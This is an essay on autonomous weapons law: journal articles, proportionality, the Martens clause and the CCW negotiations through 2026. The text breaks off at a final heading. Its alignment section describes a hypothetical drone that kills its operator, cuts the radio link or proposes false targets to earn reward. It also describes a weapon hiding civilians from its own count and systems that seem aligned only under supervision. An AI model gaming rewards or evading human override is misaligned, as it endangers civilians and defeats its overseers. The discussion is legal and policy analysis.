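# Autonomous weapons and human control in the Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies

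## The journal, the law of armed conflict and the Geneva talks

The *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies* (JIHLS) is a peer-reviewed journal about the law that protects people in wars and disasters. Its main subject is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting. Since at least 2015, it has also published articles on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms. The journal's contributors and the diplomats have both been trying to work out how much control people must keep over the use of force, and whether existing law already requires this.

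### The journal

Brill, an academic publisher in Leiden, launched the journal in 2010. A library record headed *Journal of international humanitarian legal studies* lists the imprint as Martinus Nijhoff, Brill's label for international law. A journal licence from IReL (2026), an Irish library consortium, lists Brill as a subsidiary of the Berlin company De Gruyter Brill. The journal comes out twice a year, according to the bookseller Sack, and seeks contributions from military lawyers, officials and aid practitioners as well as academics. It is a small specialist title, with an h-index of 10 on Researcher.Life's index page *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*. This means that ten of its articles have at least ten citations each.

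The journal covers more than war. The European Society of International Law, in its online journal directory, describes the journal's aim as promoting the rule of law in humanitarian emergencies, including natural disasters. Rebecca Barber's 2024 article on the United Nations' response to the earthquakes in northwest Syria is typical of this wider scope. The directory lists Russell Buchan, Emily Crawford and Rain Liivoja as editors-in-chief. It is undated and may be out of date, but the three worked together in 2021 and 2022, when they jointly wrote the opening pieces of two successive issues.

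Judging by their titles, eight of the 70 items in ten issues of the journal from 2019 to 2025, about 11 per cent, concern autonomous weapons or military AI. Five of the eight appeared in the first issue of 2019, whose contents a law blog posted as *New Issue* (2019). Three later posts on the blog list one each: Camilla Cooper's "Ensuring Lawful Use of Autonomous Weapons" in *New Issue* (2024), an article by Samuel Hartridge and Brendan Walker-Munro in *New Issue* (2025), and Emelie Andersin's study of targeting software in *New Issue* (2026), which covers the last issue of 2025. The lists posted in December 2019, December 2021, June 2022, June 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 contain none.

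Without the first issue of 2019, the share falls to three items in 60. However, the count is only a sample, which omits every volume before 2019, both issues of 2020, the first of 2021, the second of 2022 and all of 2026. The journal published on autonomous weapons in at least two of the missing years, 2015 and 2020. Counting by title also misses some relevant work. Simon McKenzie and Eve Massingham's 2021 article on protecting digital infrastructure, whose abstract appears on ScienceGate's *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies* page, touches on military operations that use automation or AI.

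### The rules

Most of the law in these articles comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but its core rules on targeting still bind them so far as those rules are also customary law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states. The five rules below are easiest to follow when applied to a single imaginary case, an artillery crew facing a village from which an enemy mortar team is firing.

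*Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The crew may fire on the mortar team but not on the farmers in the next field. The law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so the crew may not fire on the mortar team if it puts up its hands.

*Proportionality* applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. If the mortar team moves into the courtyard of a full apartment block, the commander has to weigh the likely deaths in the flats against the value of stopping one mortar. There is no agreed formula for doing this.

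*Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that has become unlawful. The crew might send up a drone to check that the men in the courtyard still have a mortar, or wait until the street empties. If a school bus then pulls up beside the building, the commander may have to stop the attack.

The *Martens clause* is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no specific rule applies, it keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. An army therefore cannot defend its use of a new weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules.

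Article 36 of the Protocol requires *legal review of new weapons*. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For instance, before the artillery crew receives a new rocket, government lawyers should have asked whether it scatters so widely that nobody could aim it at the mortar team rather than at the whole village.

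In each of these examples a person makes the judgement, whether the gunner, the commander or the reviewing lawyer. With an autonomous weapon, the gunner and commander may have to make their judgements much earlier, before anyone knows which target the weapon will find or who will be nearby.

### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is based on what the weapon does rather than its technology. The US Department of Defense, in a directive of November 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define it by the ability to "select and engage" targets without human intervention, where "engage" means attack. A fairly simple system can meet this definition without machine learning if it picks its own targets. Software that only recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person does not meet it, however sophisticated it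 is.

It is harder to say where automation ends and autonomy begins, and the phrase "meaningful human control" became popular partly because it let people avoid that question. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), a short paper published outside JIHLS, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British campaign group Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate. The group is named after the provision on weapons review. In a series of papers, including an April 2013 report on British government policy, it argued that international law requires meaningful human control over individual attacks.

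The formula immediately interested several states, which calls for a pre-emptive ban had not done. Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons. The formula is easy to understand. Its ambiguity helps negotiators, because governments with different positions can all accept it. It also replaces the intractable question of what counts as autonomous with the more manageable question of what kind and degree of control people should have over any weapon.

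The ambiguity of "meaningful human control" is also the main objection to it. Governments and scholars who favour the requirement have not settled what makes control "meaningful", so Amoroso and Tamburrini call it, as things stood in 2019, little more than an empty box. The arguments for requiring such control are largely the same as those for banning autonomous weapons: that the weapons could not comply with IHL, that there might be nobody criminally liable for what they did, and that leaving a decision over life to a machine violates human dignity. A government that accepts the phrase could therefore be accepting anything from a near-ban to little beyond what its armed forces already do, depending on how strictly the phrase is read.

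Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three functions of human control from those arguments. It must allow people to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. It must ensure that someone can be held legally responsible when a weapon's actions break the law. It must also ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including combatants.

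They then test existing proposals against these functions. They find a Dutch proposal too permissive because it would let commanders exercise their control while planning an attack. That can work when planners know the target's location in advance, but it works badly for targets of opportunity and worst for loitering weapons. Loitering weapons search an area for long periods, so the conditions that justified switching one on may have changed by the time it strikes. At the other extreme, one strict protocol for every weapon would treat a system that shoots down incoming rockets like one that targets people in a town.

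Their own solution varies the control with the use. It relies on a scale of five levels, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a supervising person can override it.
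5. A program selects and attacks within the mission set at activation, and nobody intervenes after that.

The first two levels would be the default. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules based on the mission, the surroundings and the way the weapon works. Level three might be acceptable for targets that people have chosen during planning, or where no civilians are present. The example given is the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry at the edge of the demilitarised zone. Level four might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon harder to predict, and would count heavily in favour of levels one and two. None of the suggested exceptions would allow level five.

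This answers the charge of emptiness, since a military lawyer could apply it to a particular weapon. But it moves much of the disagreement into the list of exceptions, which states would have to negotiate one by one. The scale also measures who acts, and gives little indication of how well that person understands the situation. An operator at level three who approves every suggestion within seconds has hardly more control than one at level four. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this danger and would add duties to train operators not to over-trust machines and to build systems that can explain their suggestions. They concede, however, that the more advanced AI systems of the time could not do this well enough.

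### The Geneva talks up to 2019

Amoroso and Tamburrini imagined their rules as a possible sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. The CCW has 128 parties. Its main text contains mostly general provisions, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. A state joining the CCW must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. The parties can therefore add a weapon without renegotiating the whole treaty, as they did in 1995 with a protocol against blinding lasers. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite that protocol because it came before armies had put such lasers into general use.

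The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol or a sentence in a report. The main military powers take part, so the rule ensures that they at least acquiesce in any text adopted, but it also tends to move the text towards what the most reluctant government will tolerate.

Autonomous weapons reached the CCW's agenda in 2013 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2021). Governments, campaigners and invited specialists then compared definitions and legal views at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which had no power to negotiate. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all CCW parties, and diplomats do most of the talking.

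In August 2018 the group adopted a list of "possible guiding principles", one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, states agreed on little else. At the same meeting, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Some major military powers, including the United States, opposed a binding instrument.

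The parties to the CCW endorsed a revised list of eleven principles in November 2019. The first two are that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Others call for a responsible chain of human command, legal review of new weapons in terms close to those of Article 36, and safeguards against terrorists acquiring the technology. A principle added in 2019 says that "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. This is the closest the list comes to mentioning meaningful human control. The principles are not legally binding, and a government could endorse all eleven without giving up any weapon it had or planned. The last principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject, and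 the parties extended the expert group's work into 2020 and 2021.

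## Whether an autonomous weapon could obey the law: articles from 2015, 2020 and 2025

The principles that governments endorsed in Geneva in 2019 apply IHL to autonomous weapons but do not settle whether such a weapon could comply with it. Jeroen van den Boogaard had addressed part of that question in JIHLS in 2015 by examining proportionality, which critics of the weapons sometimes cite as a major obstacle. In 2020 Diego Mauri argued in the journal that compliance would not be enough, because a machine should not decide to kill a person. In 2025 Samuel Hartridge and Brendan Walker-Munro raised the more technical problem that a weapon may pursue exactly the goal its designers set and still defeat the commander's purpose.

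### Who weighs civilian harm, and when

Jeroen van den Boogaard has worked as a lawyer in the Dutch army, head of the IHL department at the Netherlands Red Cross and senior legal adviser at the defence ministry, according to the Amsterdam Center for International Law's *PhD defense Jeroen van den Boogaard* (2019). His *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) considers features of the proportionality rule that count against autonomous weapons, and ways that using them might protect civilians better. He concludes that the weapons cannot make proportionality assessments on their own at the operational or strategic level, and that people will not disappear from the battlefield in the near future.

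In military usage, strategy concerns the war as a whole, operations concern a campaign within it, and tactics concern the individual fight. As worded, the conclusion denies only that machines can make the larger judgements, such as how much the loss of one bridge would help an offensive. It leaves open whether a machine could make a tactical assessment under the rule once people have settled those larger matters.

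His doctoral thesis shows what the assessment involves. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, divides the commander's task into four steps:

1. Assess the expected civilian damage and the anticipated military advantage.
2. Assign a value to each.
3. Compare the two values.
4. Decide whether to launch, postpone or cancel the attack.

For the second step he suggests a scale of marginal, minor, medium, major and massive. Armed forces could tie the civilian side of the scale to numbers. He cites another scholar's suggestion that two to four civilians expected to be killed or injured might count as "moderate" and five or more as "substantial". Military advantage depends much more on context, so he finds it harder to fix in advance. He also expects that in the middle of the scale reasonable commanders would disagree without any of them breaking the law.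 In close cases, he would favour civilians.

The thesis adds the probability of success as a third factor. Its example is a series of American attacks in 2003 that aimed at Saddam Hussein and killed many civilians instead. His death would have been a large military gain, but the attackers knew their information was very unreliable.

Rebecca Crootof explained on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog that the commander who authorises the attack is responsible for this weighing, not the soldier who carries it out. Anyone judging the commander afterwards must ask whether a reasonable person, with the information available at the time, would have expected excessive harm.

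The commander has to do the weighing before activating an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. In its view, the commander must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before the strike.

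### An illustration: forty minutes over a radar

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers, but weapons of this general kind exist. One is Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for and destroys enemy radars. *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020) uses it as an example of autonomy.

A commander wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar because friendly transport aircraft will fly past it in 35 minutes. The weapon can search for 40 minutes. The commander accepts at most two expected civilian deaths, which the software calculates by multiplying the number of civilians in the blast area by each one's chance of being killed. If that chance is one in four, the limit permits a strike with up to eight civilians in the area. The radar transmits only in short bursts, so the weapon might find it at any point in the search. The table shows what would happen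 at five of those points.

| Minute | What has changed | Civilians nearby | Expected deaths | Effect of the limit | Radar's military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 4 | 1 | Strike | High |
| 10 | A bus has stopped beside the radar | 12 | 3 | No strike | High |
| 18 | The bus has left | 4 | 1 | Strike | High |
| 25 | Headquarters has cancelled the flight | 4 | 1 | Strike | Low |
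| 32 | The bus is back, and the radar is guiding missiles at a rescue helicopter | 12 | 3 | No strike | Very high |

A good sensor can deal with the bus by counting the people, so that the software recalculates and the weapon holds fire until they have gone. At minute 25, however, the camera shows the same scene as at minute 18. It doesn't show that the radar has lost most of its importance, so the weapon would strike even though one expected death may now be excessive. At minute 32, the weapon would hold fire when a commander might accept three expected deaths to save the helicopter's crew. This breaks no law, because proportionality never obliges anyone to attack, but the fixed limit no longer matches the judgement it was meant to represent.

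Headquarters could signal to the weapon that the flight is cancelled, and the software could then lower the limit to zero. But a person would have had to foresee the cancellation and decide beforehand what the radar would be worth after it, so the software would still be applying that person's valuation. In van den Boogaard's terms, software can do much of the first step and all of the third, provided that a person has done the second and that person's judgement still holds.

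Applying the limit of two also requires a choice about how to treat uncertainty. A one-in-five chance of killing ten people and the certainty of killing two both give two expected deaths, but a commander might well regard the first as worse. Similarly, if there is an even chance that the signal comes from a decoy, the expected advantage halves while the danger to people nearby stays the same. Software can report both figures, but someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

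Radars are among the easier targets to classify. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike, and it counts military radars as military objectives by nature. The radar in the example passes this test for all forty minutes, but its military value changes in that time, so the test addresses distinction but not proportionality. The ICRC also proposes keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present, which would resolve the proportionality problem. A shorter search would also help, since less can change in five minutes than in forty.

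Recent scholars disagree about how far technology will move this boundary. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI will make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. That is plausible for the columns of the table that a sensor can fill in, but much less so for the last column. Martin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* that scholars have written at length about whether the weapons can comply with IHL but too little about whether IHL itself needs adapting. The radar case suggests a possible adaptation: a rule on how long a proportionality assessment may stand before someone has to renew it.

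### The argument that a machine should not kill even lawfully

Better machines would eventually remove a purely technical obstacle. Mauri (2020), in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, looks for an objection that would remain even then. He supposes that an autonomous weapon kills an enemy combatant in full compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that responsibility for the attack is clear. The Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government and a participant in the Geneva talks, would still object. Mauri had served in its delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, but writes in his own name.

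Part of the Holy See's case concerns compassion. Its representative Silvano Tomasi told the 2014 meeting of experts that decisions over life and death call for human qualities that nobody can program. A soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot, but an autonomous weapon fires once its conditions are met. Mauri concedes that this is a moral argument at best, since no rule obliges a soldier to spare a lawful target.

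In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) raises a similar worry that strict compliance with IHL could itself put autonomous weapons at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind the law. Shany also reports the opposing claim that these weapons could cause less civilian harm and less suffering than weapons operated by people. Both could be true, because soldiers break the rules out of fear and anger but also bend them out of mercy, and nobody knows what the net effect of replacing them with machines would be.

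The argument from human dignity holds that, whatever that balance, killing a person is wrong unless someone capable of understanding the act has decided on it. The Holy See told the expert group in 2017 that a human being is "only a datum" to a machine. Mauri shows that this view does not depend on Catholic belief. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, compared the weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". Ozlem Ulgen reaches a similar view from Kant's ethics, and Thompson Chengeta from Ubuntu, an African tradition in which people are fully human only in relation to others.

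To turn this into law, Mauri relies on the Martens clause, with its appeal to humanity and public conscience. The clause began as a diplomatic compromise, because the delegates at The Hague were deadlocked over how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Mauri sets out several readings of its force:

- Many lawyers and states treat it as an aid to interpretation. They point out that no weapon has ever become illegal on the basis of the clause alone.
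- Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer, thought that it makes customary humanitarian law easier to establish, by requiring less state practice and giving more weight to beliefs about what the law demands.
- The American scholar Theodor Meron allowed that it might outlaw a weapon by itself, but only in extreme cases. Mauri objects that a clause is either a binding source of law or it is not.
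- Paolo Benvenuti saw in it values that underlie all humanitarian law and take a particular form in each period. Mauri builds on this reading, on which the clause binds directly whenever treaties and custom are silent.

Mauri concludes that today's understanding of humanity requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against a person, and that the clause already prohibits autonomous killing, even without a treaty. He still favours a treaty, because a written ban would be clearer and influence more governments. He does not extend the conclusion to weapons aimed at objects.

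Mauri's own evidence makes this hard to accept as a statement of current law. More than 30 states had referred to the clause or its principles in the debate, but he finds that most used it as a moral argument or as a reason to make new law. That is weak support for a binding rule, even on Cassese's generous test. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom he cites on the other side, argue that existing IHL has no gap for the clause to fill. In Mauri's hypothetical case, the weapon has obeyed every rule on targeting, so a critic can say that the law already permits the attack. The clause applies only if the law leaves open a separate question about who or what may make the decision. Mauri thinks IHL never addressed that question because human decision-makers were taken for granted. This is a reasonable reading of history, but few governments have adopted it as law.

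### The reply that control comes before launch

Defenders of the weapons can answer that people still make the decisions, but earlier. A commander chooses the type of target, the area, the time and the tolerable harm, and the machine carries out the plan. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, supports this with military doctrine, which describes target selection as a process of several stages that narrows a pool of candidates using operational, legal and other criteria. Sari infers that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous system.

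The dignity argument also seems too broad. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it kills, and hardly anyone thinks this alone makes shelling a trench unlawful. If that distant, impersonal decision is acceptable, it is unclear why a decision to release an autonomous weapon over the same trench is not. Heller (2023) makes a broader challenge to critiques that rest on the weapon not being human. The article prompted a symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that included the reply *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

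An artillery crew, however, chooses the place and moment of a strike, while the ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, what will trigger a strike or exactly when and where it will happen. This matters most when the targets are people, who can surrender or be wounded within seconds and so gain protection that nobody could have allowed for at launch. The ICRC accepts that a human always takes the decision to attack, but still wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

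The Holy See's position leaves some room for planning. A working paper of April 2016, which Mauri adopts as his starting point, sets three conditions for significant human control. Someone must be able to call off the sortie, the operator must know all the weapon's possible courses of action, and the surroundings must be fully known and closed off. Planning could meet the last two conditions but not the first, which requires supervision until the strike and enough time to react. In New York in May 2025, the Holy See (2025) again asked for decisions over life and death to stay under meaningful human control, and backed a binding ban by 2026. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about when humans must exercise control. A commander's decision before launch can plausibly provide enough control over a short attack on an isolated radar, but it provides much less over a long search for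 people in a town.

### The alignment problem

Control before launch also assumes that the weapon will do what the commander meant. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) question that assumption in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to act as people intend. For Hartridge and Walker-Munro, the challenge is to make sure that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a military version of the problem, in which the system must stay within lawful orders, the mission's objectives and ethical limits such as avoiding civilian harm.

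The difficulty arises because designers have to turn an intention into something a computer can measure. They do this with an objective function, a "numerical function that measures and thus defines the desired outcome", according to a definition quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system receives rewards for some results and gradually learns to earn more of them. Hartridge and Walker-Munro discuss why good goals are hard to specify and why an intelligent system can pursue a foolish one. Intelligence helps a system reach its goal but doesn't make the goal sensible.

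They start from a hypothetical discussed at a military AI conference, very probably the hypothetical in the notes to their interview on the podcast Law and the Future of War. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel responsible for AI testing, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission, which deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. After press reports of a rogue drone, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never run.

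The case is therefore no evidence about any real weapon, but an example with invented numbers shows why the drone's incentive to disobey is hard to remove. Suppose the drone gets ten points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on three sites out of ten. Obedience earns 70 points, and getting rid of the operator earns 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for harming the operator, getting rid of the operator earns only 50, but cutting the radio link still earns 100. If they penalise that too, the drone can gain by firing before the operator can answer. They might instead award ten points for every refusal it obeys, but then it can earn points by proposing false targets for the operator to reject. Hartridge and Walker-Munro likewise warn that apparently simple solutions may not be effective.

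A less dramatic failure would be harder to notice. If designers trained the radar-hunting weapon by rewarding every strike within the limit of two expected deaths, it might learn to approach from angles where buildings hide some of the people nearby. It would then count fewer people, so more strikes would fall within the limit. Its log would show perfect compliance, but the weapon would not necessarily be killing fewer civilians, as the commander wanted.

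Testing catches some of this. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* proposes that a military system should pass an alignment check if extensive scenario tests show no breach of set constraints, though it concedes that current tools allow only a partial assessment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that a pass proves less than it seems to, because training rewards a system's behavior but the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown. Some AI systems, it adds, already knowingly break rules to get reward. Colijn and Podar (2025), writing about autonomous weapons for the youth campaign group Encode Justice, add that a system may appear aligned only while people supervise it.

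Hartridge and Walker-Munro connect the problem to human rights law and to the duty of states to respect and ensure respect for IHL. According to the ICRC, that duty requires a state both to determine whether its weapons can be used lawfully and to make sure that they are. Legal reviewers who looked only at hit rates would miss a badly chosen reward, so they would need to know how the developers trained the weapon and what they rewarded. In the worst case, the weapon itself could be unlawful. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using one to blind firing.

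This applies mainly to weapons that learn. A drone that follows fixed instructions to home in on radar signals may hit the wrong thing, but it will not learn to treat its operator as an obstacle. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces are developing and using them. The ICRC's own survey partly supports this: most such weapons operate where there are no civilians, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. But it also finds that armed forces are rapidly adding AI to targeting and developing swarms and offensive loitering weapons. When such systems learn, human supervision is a weaker safeguard than Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale suggests. Level four of the scale depends on a person who can override the weapon, and the override protects civilians only if training has not rewarded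 the weapon for getting around it.

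## The 2019 special issue on networked military AI, and what the Geneva talks did next

Hartridge and Walker-Munro ask whether a weapon will do what its commander meant. Six years earlier, in June 2019, a special issue of JIHLS (volume 10, issue 1) had argued that lawyers were paying too much attention to individual weapons. It includes *Beyond Killer Robots* (2019) by Hin-Yan Liu, Léonard Van Rompaey and Matthijs Maas, legal researchers at the University of Copenhagen, whose keywords include networks, the Internet of Things and the CCW. Each of the three also contributed a separate article. They all argue that the debate had focused on the single "killer robot" and overlooked much of what AI was changing in war. Gary Schaub's article in the same issue starts from the control that armed forces already exercise over violence, and finds the problem less new.

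### The trouble with studying one weapon at a time

An invented case, again with the mortar team in the village, illustrates the complaint. A drone films the village, and a program at headquarters combines the film with intercepted phone signals to mark one house as the mortar's likely position. A second program ranks that house above nine other targets and assigns it to the nearest gun. An officer with a minute to decide approves the strike. Under the usual definition, nothing in this chain is an autonomous weapon, because the officer approves the strike. But the officer has seen only what the software passed on. If the house turns out to be full of farmers, the mistake could have begun at almost any step.

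Van Rompaey (2019), in *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks*, argues that people tend to imagine autonomous weapons as replacements for human soldiers. They therefore expect these weapons to have something like a soldier's body and individual mind, and they overlook technology that doesn't. The two programs in the example have no body and make no final decision, so a discussion of robot soldiers would leave out both. Van Rompaey proposes starting from the whole network of people and machines and studying how the technology influences human decisions in war.

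This suits the law of targeting fairly well, since its duties fall on people. The officer must do what is feasible to verify the target, and whether a glance at a screen is enough depends on what the programs have already done with the evidence. But it is hard to know where to set the limit, because maps, weather reports and staff briefings also influence commanders, and a treaty on everything that influences them would cover most of an army.

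Liu's own article applies the complaint to legal scholarship. Liu argues that by 2019 the legal debate on autonomous weapons had stagnated, and had arguably reached the limits of legal doctrine, because lawyers treated autonomy as the weapons' defining feature. The law distinguishes agents, who can bear duties, from objects, which people use. An autonomous weapon seems to fall between the two, so lawyers keep returning to the same questions about who controls it, who is liable for it and whether it can comply with the rules.

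Liu sets out two other ways to frame the same technology, as networks and as systems. Liu suggests that the autonomy framing raises the easiest questions because they are at least recognisable legal problems, whereas the other two lead to "legal mysteries" for which neither law nor regulation has a ready response. In the village, a court could ask whether the officer was reckless, but it is much less clear what it should ask if the officer, the programmers and the drone crew all did their jobs properly and the harm came from the way their work fitted together. Liu thinks regulators must still take such questions seriously, and that doing so strengthens the case for a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons.

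One objection to that last step is that a moratorium must define what it suspends, and this one would suspend autonomous weapons, the category whose dominance Liu criticises. It would not have stopped anything in the village example.

Maas (2019), in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI*, looks further ahead, to what new technology does to rules once they exist. He warns that efforts aimed narrowly at keeping meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons may find that the technology has gone round them. He distinguishes two ways in which this can happen:

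- *Direct disruption* occurs when a new capability escapes the categories of an existing regime. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, would miss a program such as Israel's Lavender, which recommends people as targets for officers to approve.
- *Indirect disruption* occurs when new capabilities change the risks, or the incentives or values of the states developing them. A government might accept a ban while the weapons work badly, for instance, and regret it once enemy jamming has made remotely piloted drones useless.

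Maas wants governance that can withstand or adapt to such changes. He discusses two objections to the idea, then compares the advantages and shortcomings of three approaches. He offers considerations for choosing among them but no definitive blueprint. Some caution is hard to avoid, because a rule that names a technology is clear but dates quickly, while a general rule lasts longer but leaves each government to decide what it means. Regular revision would help only if governments kept agreeing on the revisions.

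### The control that armed forces already have

Schaub (2019), in *Controlling the Autonomous Warrior*, argues that states can build on existing experience to control weapons with autonomous functions. He describes the state as a principal that gives tasks to its agents, the armed forces, and has to make sure they carry them out as intended. States have had this problem for centuries, and have adapted their institutions as weapons gained range and killing power. Schaub's main example is air forces, which states have brought under substantial and effective control despite their distance, speed and lethality. He expects autonomous systems to change command arrangements most visibly in air forces, and later in other parts of the armed forces.

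Schaub describes two kinds of strategy for keeping meaningful human control over artificial agents. Agent-centric strategies treat a machine's emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed directly, as similar to human judgement. Institutional strategies improve people's ability to understand, question, monitor and audit what the machine does. He argues that the two together can improve human control over warfare, as earlier adaptations did.

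The historical point usefully corrects Liu. Armies have long relied on chains of people in which nobody sees the whole, and they have procedures for finding out afterwards what went wrong. But the comparison is weaker for machines that learn. A pilot can explain a decision and fears a court martial, while auditing a machine depends on someone being able to reconstruct why it acted. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that this was possible for the more advanced systems of 2019. Treating emergent behaviour as a kind of judgement also comes close to picturing the weapon as a soldier, the mistake Van Rompaey describes.

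### What the expert group agreed

In November 2023, the parties to the CCW gave the Group of Governmental Experts a more definite task than it had in 2019. The group was to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The CCW's *Final report* (2025) reproduces this mandate. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, gathered governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it from 2024 onwards.

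The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The parts need not be in a single body, so a drone, a ground radar and a program on a distant server could together form one system. This partly matches Van Rompaey's view. The draft also calls for states to counter bias in data sets, provide understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

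However, the description covers only combinations that can work without the operator. If the village chain cannot fire until the officer approves, the description excludes the whole chain, including the two programs that did most of the work. The special issue's complaint still holds on this point.

The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would have written "meaningful human control". It then suggests what this might involve:

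- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can make on its own;
- human intervention before a system can significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the system in time, or for it to destroy or neutralise itself.

These measures put something into what Amoroso and Tamburrini had called an empty box, though the draft says only that states "should" take them.

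The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week and called the result monumental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

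The ICRC was also disappointed. It said the group had reaffirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It added that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The December draft had prohibited the use of systems if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as IHL requires.

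One part of the final text became stronger. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day of the group's work that the description is based on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design. A government therefore could not exempt an armed drone by calling it mainly a reconnaissance aircraft.

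The final text excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch said that a particular enemy formation could count as a specific group of targets, but that a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection could not. The description would therefore cover a drone sent to find any radar in a district, but not a missile that a crew fires at a known column of tanks. Because the test isn't tied to a particular technology, it should hold up fairly well under what Maas calls direct disruption, at least for weapons that can act without an operator.

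Governments disagreed on how much the text would oblige them to do. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said the forms and methods of human control should be left to states. Russia's approach would rely on the institutions Schaub describes, but without an international standard for judging how well they work.

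### Majorities in New York

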